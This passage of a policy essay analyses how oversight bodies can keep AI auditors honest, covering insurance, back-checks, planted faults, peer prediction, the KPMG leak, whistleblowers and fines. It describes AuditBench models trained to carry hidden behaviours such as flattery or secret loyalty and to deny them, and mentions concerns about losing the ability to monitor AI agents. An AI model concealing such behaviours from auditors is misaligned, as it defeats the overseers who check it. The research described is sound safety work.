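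Governments have steadier funding and can give their staff access to secret information. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. They would leave audits of security and company governance, along with tests that need no inside access, mostly to private auditors under public supervision. A large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this, and they would be hard to recruit. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, which pays more than universities can.

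A government auditor depends on the favour of politicians, who may want a national champion to succeed or a troublesome company to fail. Hatheway describes how the Trump administration reorganised the federal centre that tests AI models, then in May 2026 considered asking a group of officials and industry executives to develop options for vetting new models. She argues that rules designed with the companies under review would not be independent. Industry can therefore still influence a publicly paid auditor through the officials who appoint it.

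### Whether insurers would be stricter

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance and rejects private verifiers that developers hire for themselves. An insurer that accepts a false report has to pay the claims if the system then causes harm, so it has a reason to choose a careful auditor over a flattering one.

American insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to test electrical products when electricity brought new fire risks, as Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* notes. An insurer can also have more reason to invest in safety than its customers do. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fireproofing, which protects the neighbours as well as the owner. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house the fireproofing protects, whereas the owner ignores the benefit to the neighbours.

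Some people making this case have an interest in it. People with ties to an AI insurer wrote the Transformer article. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells such insurance, has also given money to AVERI, whose founder expects insurers to demand audits. The argument may still be right, and it can be tested by asking what an insurer would save by being strict.

An insurer never pays more than the limit of its policy, or more than it has. It will therefore pay for a stricter audit only when

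fall in the chance of disaster × most the insurer could have to pay > extra cost of the audit

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster would cause $100 billion of harm and that the insurer's policy covers $1 billion. A stricter audit costs an extra $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.8%. That reduction is worth 0.002 × $100 billion, or $200 million a year, to society, but only 0.002 × $1 billion, or $2 million, to the insurer, so the insurer won't pay for the stricter audit. A disaster ten times worse wouldn't change the insurer's decision, because the policy would still cover only $1 billion.

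Insurers would therefore be strict about losses they could afford and too lax about much larger ones. Insurance might work well for mistakes that cost a business customer a few million dollars, but it is weakest for the catastrophes that most worry regulators. The developer has a similar problem because, as Lawfare explains, a company's liability is in effect capped at what it can pay, and the victims bear the rest. But a large developer may be able to pay far more than $1 billion, in which case it already has more to lose from a disaster than its insurer does.

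The example also shows that the cover need not equal the whole loss, because the stricter audit becomes worth buying once the insurer could have to pay more than $2.5 billion ($5 million ÷ 0.002). An oversight body could therefore make insurers stricter by requiring more cover, although the required cover would have to be higher for audits that cost more or reduce the risk less. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that developers raise the money by issuing catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put up the money in advance and lose it if a defined disaster happens. The government could require a minimum amount of this cover for a licence. The bonds would ensure the money was there, but a developer that also chose who assessed the risk for investors would be in much the same position as a company paying for its own credit rating.

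Insurers may also refuse to sell this insurance. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. If no insurer would sell it, compulsory insurance would in effect ban AI development, and a government under pressure to lift the ban might accept very low cover.

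Even willing insurers know too little about how their customers use AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that they can't see which models their customers use or whether the safety measures that customers describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers learned to price the risk without learning to check what customers did about it. A piece in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification has to come before insurance, because insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic AI risk. If so, insurers can't replace an oversight body that admits and checks auditors, because they will need those auditors themselves.

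If the developer chooses the insurer, it can shop for one that asks for an easy audit. A lenient insurer takes on more risk and should charge more, which discourages this shopping when the risk is of ordinary losses. Higher premiums do little to discourage it when the risk is of losses above the policy's limit, because insurers don't charge for harm they will never have to pay for.

One way around this is to make developers insure each other. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), whose author has an address at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, recommends a compulsory scheme that focuses on catastrophes and encourages a specialised insurer or a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) carried a related proposal to make developers share the cost of catastrophes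 that one of them can't pay for, which would give each a financial reason to watch its rivals. The German inspection bodies known as TÜV began in a similar way. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure their boilers.

Rival developers who share losses through a mutual insurer have the expertise to spot a bad audit and a reason to complain about it. But they also share the cost of strict audits, and each of them will be audited. A few developers could save money and trouble by agreeing to accept lenient audits of one another, especially if they expected the worst losses to fall on the public. A mutual would therefore be safer if the oversight body, rather than the developers, assigned the auditors.

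## Checking whether an audit was honest

Even an auditor chosen and paid by the oversight body can invent results, so someone has to check its work. In Gujarat, the back-checkers could sample the same chimney again. An AI oversight body rarely has a known correct answer to compare a report against, but it can gather evidence about the auditor. It can repeat part of the audit, plant known faults, compare two auditors' reports, look for patterns across many reports, and protect insiders who come forward.

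### Telling dishonesty from error

Honest measurement errors should fall in both directions, so errors that consistently favour the client are a sign of bias. Suppose an auditor reports how often a model complies with harmful requests. Luck and small differences in method will make the figure too high in some audits and too low in others, but an auditor that wants to please the developer only has a reason to make it too low. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors' readings at Gujarat's plants under the old system averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks, whereas random errors would have averaged close to zero.

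Suppose an oversight body rechecks an auditor's figures and finds 12 clear disagreements, 11 of which favour the developer. If errors were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this favourable to the developer would happen about 0.3% of the time. Three disagreements that all favoured the developer would be weak evidence of bias, because chance alone would produce that result one time in eight.

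This test doesn't work for missed faults. An honest auditor may overlook real faults but will rarely report ones that don't exist, so nearly all its mistakes of this kind also favour the developer. The oversight body should instead check whether the auditor misses more faults for clients who can reward it. Suppose an auditor misses 20% of planted or later-discovered faults at developers that can't rehire it, and 50% at a developer that also buys its consulting. If the faults were about equally hard to find, lack of skill can't explain the difference.

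A record skewed in the client's favour shows that an auditor's reports are unreliable, which may be reason enough to stop accepting them. It doesn't prove that the auditor lied, because unconscious bias also favours the client. Proof of lying usually has to come from the auditor's own files or staff, for example a log of a failed test that the report left out.

### Repeating part of the audit

A back-check of an AI audit could work like this:

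1. The auditor submits its report together with a complete record of its tests, including those it decided not to use.
2. The oversight body then draws at random the parts it will repeat.
3. Someone with no ties to the auditor or the developer repeats them on the same version of the model.
4. The oversight body compares the results, allowing for chance.

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a back-check can get a different result even if the audit was honest. Suppose the auditor reported that a model complied with 3 of 200 harmful requests, and the back-check finds 6 of 200. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the developer's favour about a quarter of the time. If the back-check finds 14 of 200, chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time, and the auditor needs to explain the difference.

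The developer must keep an exact copy of the audited model, with its safeguards and settings, or the checker will be testing something else. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors automate their procedures and make them reproducible wherever feasible. This would also make back-checks cheap, because repeating an automated test takes little more than computing time. Interviews and expert attacks cost nearly as much the second time, and an employee who has already answered a question has had time to prepare. If a second expert finds a way around a model's safeguards that the first one missed, the second may be more skilled, so the miss alone doesn't show that the first audit was dishonest.

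A surprise back-check is also harder to arrange for an AI model than for a factory. The checker needs the developer's cooperation to access the model, so the developer will know about the back-check and could warn the auditor. The warning would help little if the auditor had already handed over its records.

The checker could be corrupt too. Strulovici's *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (2021) models guardians who watch one another in a chain, where any two neighbours can make a corrupt deal. If the guardians have no ethical motives and the rewards and punishments they can face are limited, monitoring fails altogether. This result is a reason not to rely on adding more layers of hired checkers, although real checkers have some scruples. Gujarat's engineering colleges, for example, reported readings that embarrassed the auditors.

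### Inspecting the auditor's files

An inspector can also check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its conclusion, without repeating any tests. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created under a 2002 law, does this for auditors of American public companies. It inspects firms with at least 100 such clients every year and other firms at least once every three years.

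The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes a typical inspection of a large firm. The inspectors chose 64 audits: 48 for their risks, 12 at random, and 4 for a team that studies current topics such as sending audit work offshore. They reviewed only part of each audit, mostly the difficult areas. They had the auditor's records and the client's public disclosures, but no direct access to the client's managers or books. They concluded that Deloitte had not obtained enough evidence to support its opinion in three of the 64 audits. In one, it had tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices that some of the client's business units used to record revenue.

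A deficiency in a financial auditor's file doesn't necessarily mean that the client's accounts were wrong. This makes file inspection attractive for AI audits, because an inspector doesn't need to know how dangerous a model is to see that the auditor ran only 40 of the 200 tests it reported. But a file can look complete even though the developer withheld the most important records, and an inspector who sees only the file may never find out.

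The latest results came out in August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report that inspectors found deficiencies of this kind in 8% of the 2025 sample at the four largest firms, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. The rates at the next two firms were 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton. The PCAOB gave a rate of 39% for all inspected firms together in 2024.

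These rates don't describe audits in general, because the inspectors mostly choose risky ones. At Deloitte, none of the 24 audits they picked at random in 2024 and 2025 was deficient. That is encouraging but weak evidence, since a firm with deficiencies in 10% of its audits would still have about an 8% chance of having none in a random sample of 24. An AI oversight body that selects audits both by risk and at random should publish the random results separately, so that readers can estimate how common poor audits are.

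The sudden improvement at the largest firms has also raised doubts about the inspectors. The rate at Ernst & Young fell from 28% to 5% in a year, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) puts the odds that chance explains this fall at 1 in 6,000 and suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms also see their reports in draft and have 30 days to challenge the findings. Successful challenges could explain why the four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, when the previous year's all had the same date.

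The author calls this explanation speculative. The calculation suggests that luck is an unlikely cause, but the PCAOB warns that it examines a different mix of audits each year, so results from different years are not necessarily comparable. Outsiders can't settle the question because the drafts are confidential. An AI oversight body could avoid the same suspicion by publishing how many findings it withdrew after auditors objected, and why.

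### How KPMG got the inspectors' list

The public learns much less from an inspection if the auditor knows in advance which files the inspectors will open. PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in 23 of 50 audits in their 2013 inspection of KPMG, another of the four largest firms. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) describes how the firm's senior staff tried to improve its inspection results.

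In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on inspections of the firm. He brought the confidential list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. Sweet testified that on his second day a senior partner told him to remember where his paycheck came from. KPMG does not appear to have altered any files that year, because it had already locked all but two. In 2016 senior staff obtained the new list and oversaw revisions to audit files after KPMG had issued its audit reports. The firm's inspection results improved substantially. Senior staff obtained the list again in 2017, but colleagues discovered the scheme and reported it to the firm's leaders before anyone could change the files.

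KPMG admitted the facts and agreed to pay $50 million to settle this case and a separate one over cheating on training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Prosecutors also won fraud convictions against a former PCAOB inspection leader and a former KPMG partner, but later conceded that they had not proved the inspection information was "property", as the fraud law required. An appeals court sent the case back for dismissal in December 2023, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023). A law on AI auditing could avoid this problem by making it an offence to leak or use inspection plans.

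An oversight body can also make a leak less useful. KPMG gave a consultant the PCAOB's confidential selection criteria to help predict which audits the PCAOB would inspect. If the oversight body draws audits at random on the morning of the inspection, nobody can predict the selection and there is no list to leak beforehand. Locked files helped in 2015, but KPMG controlled the lock, so AI auditors could instead deposit a copy of their test records with the oversight body on the day they report.

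### Planting known faults

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes testing a monitor with questions whose answers the employer already knows. Rahman's 2010 draft gives the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. Bob has no reason to count if Ann pays him the same whatever he reports, and if she pays him extra for finding mismatches, he can report them without counting. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he can be sure of his wage only by counting.

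Suppose an oversight body gives an auditor a series of test systems and plants a serious fault in one in five of them. It pays $500,000 when the auditor finds a planted fault and $125,000 when it correctly passes a clean system. The auditor's average pay per system, in thousands of dollars, is then:

testing every system and reporting the truth: 0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 125 = 200

reporting a fault every time without testing: 0.2 × 500 = 100

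passing every system without testing: 0.8 × 125 = 100

Assuming its tests always find the fault, the auditor gains $100,000 per system by testing, so it will test if testing costs less than that.

Ann knows the till is right unless she or someone else has taken money, but an oversight body can't assume that a real AI system has no faults just because nobody planted one. An auditor paid like Bob would lose money by reporting a genuine fault that the oversight body didn't know about. The oversight body should therefore grade auditors only on the faults it planted, and require evidence for every reported fault so that auditors can't profit from guessing.

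Researchers have started to build suitable test models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with public weights, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flattered users, for example, while others were secretly loyal to a country or opposed AI regulation. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

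The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the model under investigation to continue. A tool meant to push the model towards honesty by altering its internal calculations reduced success to 22.3%. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing their behaviour, but much less often on models trained on example conversations.

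An oversight body would therefore need to know how hard each planted fault was to find before blaming an auditor for missing it. An honest auditor with a 58% chance of finding each fault would miss three in a row about 7% of the time. With a 35.5% chance, it would miss all three about 27% of the time. The agent in these experiments ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and had a fixed budget for its investigation. Skilled people or stronger agents might do better, so the oversight body should measure how hard the faults are to find using auditors like the ones it plans to test.

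The AuditBench models would not make a good test of honesty, because auditors would recognise them immediately. Each plays PRISM-4, a model from a fictitious company, and anyone can download and study them. A dishonest auditor would do its best work on such a test and then go back to pleasing its real clients. Airport security agencies avoid this problem by superimposing images of bombs on the screens that inspectors watch during their normal work.

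To do the same in an AI audit, the oversight body would have to plant a fault in a copy of the developer's own model or in the records the auditor sees. That requires skilled engineers and very tight security. The developer also mustn't know which copy contains the fault, because the scheme fails, as Rahman concedes, if the person being monitored tells the monitor the answer. A cheaper option is for the oversight body to use a real fault it already knows about, perhaps from an incident report, and see whether the auditor finds and reports it. Duflo and colleagues similarly argue that pollution in Gujarat varied enough on its own for back-checks to replace planted faults.

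### Comparing two auditors

If two auditors examine the same system without consulting each other, the oversight body can investigate where they disagree. According to Jefferson Public Radio, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 that suggested giving several groups the same access as a company's own safety staff. A full second audit would be expensive, since a new auditor's first audit cost $1.3 million in the earlier example. The oversight body could save money by asking the second auditor to examine only a random part of the system.

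Paying two auditors for agreeing with each other doesn't make them honest. If most systems pass, an auditor whose tests found a fault may still expect the other to report a pass, and would then earn more by doing the same. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed a method called peer prediction. The oversight body uses each auditor's report to predict what the other will report, and pays that auditor according to how accurate the prediction is.

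An example in Miller and colleagues' 2004 draft supplies the probabilities. Half of all systems are good, and an honest auditor's tests show a pass for 85% of good systems and 45% of bad ones. After one auditor's tests show a pass, the other's tests have a 71.2% chance of showing a pass as well. After one auditor's tests show a fail, that chance is 53.6%. Suppose the oversight body pays each auditor:

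payment = $150,000 + $100,000 × ln(probability that its report implied for the other's actual report)

The payments are then, in thousands of dollars:

| This auditor reports | The other reports a pass | The other reports a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 116 | 26 |
| Fail | 88 | 73 |

If the other auditor is honest and this auditor's tests show a fail, reporting the fail earns 0.536 × $88,000 + 0.464 × $73,000, or about $81,000 on average. Falsely reporting a pass earns 0.536 × $116,000 + 0.464 × $26,000, or about $74,000. Honesty pays better even though the other auditor will probably report a pass, because the payment after a reported pass drops to $26,000 if the prediction is wrong. Honesty also pays better when the tests show a pass, so neither auditor gains by lying if it expects the other to tell the truth.

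If both auditors always report a pass, each earns $116,000 every time. An auditor that reported a fail instead would earn only $88,000, so neither has a reason to change. Two honest auditors would earn about $87,000 each on average, and would also have to pay for their tests.

Later researchers found this problem in many versions of peer prediction. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) offers a method that pays more for honesty than for always giving the same answer. The method can't pay more for honesty than for an agreement to swap the two words, so that both auditors write "pass" when they find a fault and "fail" when they don't. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) cites laboratory research in which people did not always tell the truth under peer prediction,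 perhaps because more than one way of behaving was stable.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) describes another proposal, which is to check a random share of reports against the truth. Planted faults would make this possible for AI audits. Without such checks, peer prediction is a poor defence against collusion, because the two auditors know what the developer wants to hear and can both report "pass" without speaking to each other. The differences in pay are also small compared with the $600,000 that the imaginary auditor stood to gain from a favourable report.

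Comparing reports can still be useful without these payments. If one auditor finds a serious fault and the other doesn't, the oversight body knows which test records to read first. Agreement is less informative because two honest auditors who rely on the same records from the developer or use the same methods will often make the same mistake.

### Patterns across reports

An oversight body that collects many reports can look for results that honest testing would be unlikely to produce. The false readings in Gujarat were detectable because they clustered just below the legal limit. AI audits could show the same pattern wherever a score determines whether a developer may release a model or has to add safeguards.

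Suppose the limit on a test of dangerous abilities is 20%. Among many audits, 14 report scores of 18% to 20% and only one reports 20% to 22%. If true scores were spread evenly across this narrow range, a split at least this favourable would happen by chance about once in 2,000 times.

Auditors may still be honest when many scores fall just below a 20% limit. A developer that scores 23% in its own tests might improve its safeguards until it scores 19%, and only then call in the auditor. Back-checks, which repeat the auditor's tests, can show whether this happened. If the repeat scores are also just below 20%, developers have been getting under the limit before the audit. If many of them are above 20%, the auditors have been lowering the scores they report. Getting just under the limit can still be a problem if developers have trained the model to do well on the test without making it safer,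 but in that case the auditor hasn't been dishonest.

Results from repeated tests of a model should vary by chance, so results that hardly vary may be invented. An auditor might also give lower risk scores to developers that buy its other services, or run fewer tests for them. To find such patterns, the oversight body needs the full reports in a standard format and details of the auditors' financial ties.

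This analysis costs little but needs a lot of data. It could work for hiring software, where one law can produce hundreds of audits a year, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers. A dishonest auditor that knows about the analysis can also spread out its false results to avoid detection. However, it would then have to report some scores well below the limit, which a back-check would expose more easily.

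### Protecting insiders

People who saw an audit done can reveal things that no test of the model would. KPMG's own staff exposed the use of the stolen list in 2017. An auditor's employees may know that a manager deleted a finding, and a developer's employees may know that the company hid a record from the auditor. Listening to them takes little effort, but some will be mistaken or have a grudge. An oversight body should therefore use their reports to decide where to look, and then find evidence that doesn't depend on their word.

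A dispute at OpenAI shows why insiders may fear talking openly to outside auditors. In October 2026 the company confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied.

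OpenAI gave a different account. It said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out (Global News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). In a longer statement, it said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter (ETV Bharat, *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'*, 2026). It didn't say what the breach was, because it generally keeps employment matters private. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

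The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company might keep the details of the dismissals private whether its reason for them was good or bad. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. In its longer statement, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and was committed to embedding them in the company. Whichever account is true, other employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't know how much it is safe to tell an auditor.

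Clear written rules would help both developers and their employees. They could state what employees may tell an approved auditor, who may authorise them to say more, and how they can appeal to the oversight body if they are dismissed. AB 1405 wouldn't protect a developer's employee in this situation, because its protection applies only to the audit firm's employees. A developer should still be able to discipline someone who gives away trade secrets unrelated to the audit.

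Legal protection and anonymity may not be enough when only a few people could have known about the wrongdoing. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel model this problem in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014). An official relies on a single informed person to decide whether to intervene against someone who may be corrupt. The corrupt person can threaten to retaliate against the informant if the official intervenes. If the official always acts on a report and never acts without one, an intervention reveals that the informant spoke. That gives the informant good reason to stay silent, so the official should make the response depend less closely on the report.

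Suppose an audit firm threatens to dismiss the only employee who knows about a false report if the oversight body opens an investigation. If the oversight body investigates after every complaint and never otherwise, complaining raises the employee's risk of dismissal from 0% to 100%. Now suppose it investigates 70% of the time after a complaint and 20% of the time without one. Complaining then raises the risk from 20% to 70%, half the previous increase. An investigation is also much weaker evidence that the employee complained. If the firm had put the chance of a complaint at 5%, an investigation raises its estimate to only about 16%, so carrying out the threat would usually mean dismissing someone who had kept quiet.

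This protection means the oversight body doesn't investigate 30% of complaints straight away, even though some may be urgent. The investigations it opens without a complaint can also serve as random back-checks. The body also has to hide what it was told. Asking for the test log from one particular afternoon may reveal the source, so it is safer to ask for the whole month's logs.

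## Setting the rate of checks, the pay and the penalties

Checks deter an auditor from lying only if the auditor would lose enough when a check exposed a false report. An oversight body therefore has to set the rate of checks, auditors' pay and the penalties for false reports together.

### When honesty pays

An auditor thinking of filing a false report can compare the gain with the likely loss. Call the gain B. The oversight body checks the report with probability p, and a check exposes a false report with probability q, so a lie comes to light with probability p × q. The auditor then loses its right to audit, which costs it V, the profit it expected from all its future audits. It also pays a fine, L. Honesty is at least as profitable as lying when

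p × q × (V + L) ≥ B

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor has five clients, each worth $1 million in future profit. One of them will leave if its report is unfavourable, so B is $1 million. The auditor would lose all five clients if it were caught writing a false report, so V is $5 million. If the oversight body checks 20% of reports and a check exposes half of the false ones, a false report has a 10% chance of being exposed. To deter a false report, the auditor must stand to lose at least $10 million, so the fine has to be at least $5 million. Without a fine, the oversight body would have to check 40% of reports.

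The table shows the share of reports the oversight body would have to check for this auditor.

| Fine | Checks expose 50% of false reports | Checks expose 25% | Checks expose 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 80% | Impossible |
| $5 million | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| $15 million | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| $35 million | 5% | 10% | 25% |

AI auditing may be closest to the right-hand column, because a checker who depends on the developer for records can miss the same things as the original auditor. If a check exposes a false report only 10% of the time, even checking every report won't make honest reporting more profitable than false reporting unless there is also a fine.

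Heavy fines and few checks seem best in the table, because a fine costs the oversight body almost nothing to impose, but they increase the harm done when a check wrongly condemns an honest report. Suppose this happens in 5% of checks on honest reports. At a 20% rate of checks, an honest auditor then has a 1% chance of being punished on each audit. The fine has to rise from $5 million to $6 million to keep honesty worthwhile, and the risk of a mistake costs the honest auditor an average of $100,000 per audit. Rarer checks with a much larger fine would cost the auditor about the same on average, but a single mistake could then bankrupt it.

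Langenbucher points out that start-up auditors have no reputation to lose yet, so it may be rational for them to win business by being lenient. If the auditor in the example had only one client, V would be $1 million instead of $5 million, and the fine would have to be $9 million. The largest fines would therefore fall on the auditors least able to pay them. The oversight body could instead check every report from a newcomer, which would reduce the necessary fine to $1 million.

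### When the bribe is larger than the auditor

A developer can offer an auditor far more than next year's fee. If an unfavourable report would delay a new model and cost the developer $50 million, the developer could offer the auditor nearly that much to keep quiet. With a 10% chance of exposure, the auditor would have to stand to lose $500 million for a $50 million bribe to be unattractive.

No specialist AI auditor has anything like that to lose. If the auditor expects $5 million in future profit and owns $10 million, it can lose at most $15 million. A fine of $495 million would deter it no more than a fine of $10 million, because it can't pay more than it has. Economists call this limited liability, a broader use of the term than the legal rule that shareholders don't have to pay their company's debts. Even if every lie came to light, this auditor would still gain by accepting a bribe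 of more than $15 million. Prison sentences can further deter the people who sign false reports, regardless of what they own, but prosecutors would have to prove that those people lied.

The oversight body therefore has to punish the developer too. Let G be what the developer gains from a false report and F the fine it pays if the report is exposed. The auditor will want a bribe of at least p × q × (V + L), and the developer will pay at most G − p × q × F. They have nothing to gain from a deal when

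p × q × (V + L + F) ≥ G

If the auditor stands to lose $15 million, the developer's fine has to be at least $485 million. That is less than a tenth of a year's revenue for any developer large enough to need a licensed auditor under the FRONTIER Act bill. How the oversight body divides the total between them makes no difference as long as each can pay its share, because the developer can offset a higher fine on the auditor by offering a larger bribe. The oversight body could also take back the gain directly, by making the developer withdraw the model for longer than the delay it avoided.

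This fine has to be for hiding a fault, because a fine for having one can make bribery worse. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) shows this with a model in which shareholders use an auditor to watch a manager. A harsher punishment for the manager raises the bribe he is willing to offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. If the oversight body fined the developer $20 million for any serious fault that an auditor reported, the auditor's silence would save the developer $70 million instead of $50 million. The two sides would then need to have $700 million at stake to deter them from colluding.

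A developer that faced no penalty for faults would have little reason to avoid them. In Kofman and Lawarree's model, auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose. But maximum deterrence is not the best policy, even when punishments are unlimited and audits are free. An oversight body might therefore impose moderate penalties for faults revealed in an audit and severe ones for faults that the developer knew about and hid. It would need evidence that the developer knew, perhaps from the developer's own test results, because an auditor can also lie on its own initiative in the hope of future work.

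### Higher pay and the threat of dismissal

In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed paying law enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere and dismissing those caught taking bribes. Higher pay raises V because it makes the job more painful to lose. As Duflo and colleagues summarise the argument, better-paid agents will be less corrupt if someone supervises them. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

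Raising fees doesn't reduce the share of reports that must be checked if the developer chooses the auditor. Suppose the oversight body sets higher fees, so that each of the auditor's five clients is worth $2 million in future profit. V doubles to $10 million, but B also doubles, because an honest report now costs the auditor a $2 million client. The oversight body would still have to check 40% of reports.

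If the oversight body assigns the auditor, the auditor no longer loses the client by reporting honestly. The developer might still tempt the auditor with $1 million of consulting work. B then stays at $1 million while V rises to $10 million, so the oversight body needs to check only 20% of reports, even without a fine.

But higher pay can be an expensive way to reduce the number of checks. If each client means five more yearly audits, the extra $5 million comes to $200,000 on each of 25 audits. If a check costs $300,000, checking 40% of reports instead of 20% would cost an extra $60,000 per audit. Higher fees might still be worth paying if they helped auditors hire skilled people away from developers. Becker and Stigler suggested recovering the cost by charging enforcers an entry fee, which resembles the bond an AI auditor might post.

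An audit firm about to close has no future audit income to protect, however well the work pays, and neither does a lead auditor about to move to another industry. Becker and Stigler proposed a pension that a dishonest enforcer would forfeit. An oversight body could similarly hold back part of every audit fee for several years. This suits AI auditing, where a false report may take that long to come to light, but small auditors might need a loan to pay their staff in the meantime.

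### Sending in a second auditor at random

If the oversight body can't ensure that its usual auditors are honest, it can sometimes send in one it trusts more. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* compares internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. The best contract may use the external auditors at random. In AI, an ordinary commercial auditor might examine every model while a government institute repeated some of the audits.

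The second auditor could repeat the whole audit or only part of it. Suppose that a full repeat costs $1.3 million and exposes 80% of false reports, while a partial check costs $300,000 and exposes 50%. Without a fine, keeping the auditor with five clients honest takes a 20% chance of exposure. The oversight body can achieve that by fully repeating 25% of audits, at an average of $325,000 for every audit, repeated or not, or by partially checking 40%, at an average of $120,000. But if partial checks exposed only 15% of false reports, even checking every audit would not reach 20%, and the oversight body would have to pay for full repeats or impose a fine.

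These calculations depend on Kofman and Lawarree's assumption that the second auditor never colludes. A government institute comes closest to this, because developers don't pay it. If the second auditor were a commercial firm hoping to work for the same developer, the developer might bribe both auditors.

### Paying auditors for the faults they find

Paying auditors a bounty for each confirmed fault seems an efficient way to make them work harder, since the government pays only for results. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models the effect of such payments on a market of 50 AI auditors and 50 AI companies. An auditor can either invest in good methods, which catch 60% of unsafe companies, or save the money and catch none. The government can't see which option an auditor has chosen, but the companies can, and they then decide how safely to behave. Over time, auditors and companies copy their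 most successful peers.

Bounties fail in this model, however much is spent on them. Companies that face a good auditor behave safely, so the auditor finds nothing, earns no bounty and can't recover the cost of its methods. It then stops investing in them, and the companies go back to behaving unsafely.

Bova recommends paying every auditor and taking the money back if the government later discovers an unsafe company that the auditor should have caught. In the main version of the model, good methods cost 1 unit and the payment is 1.2 units. When companies behave safely only under good auditors, a good auditor keeps the payment and gains 0.2 units, while a poor one returns it and gains nothing. Many auditors in the simulation invested in good methods under this scheme, but some later became complacent and cut back, which allowed unsafe behaviour to return. Adding bounties made the scheme less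 effective.

The bad auditors in this model are lazy rather than corrupt, and nobody tries to bribe them, so the result is evidence about how to reward effort. It doesn't show that the payments would stop an auditor from hiding what it had found. The scheme also depends on the government discovering some unsafe companies on its own. Its benefits were weaker with ten AI companies than with 50, which is a reason for caution because only a handful of developers build the most advanced models.

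An oversight body can also create a bounty by accident. Bova warns that a system that gave auditors higher trust ratings for detecting unsafe behaviour would act as a bounty if good ratings brought in work. Damaging findings, such as METR's criticisms of Anthropic, are useful evidence that an auditor is honest, but they become less useful once auditors know that the oversight body is counting them.

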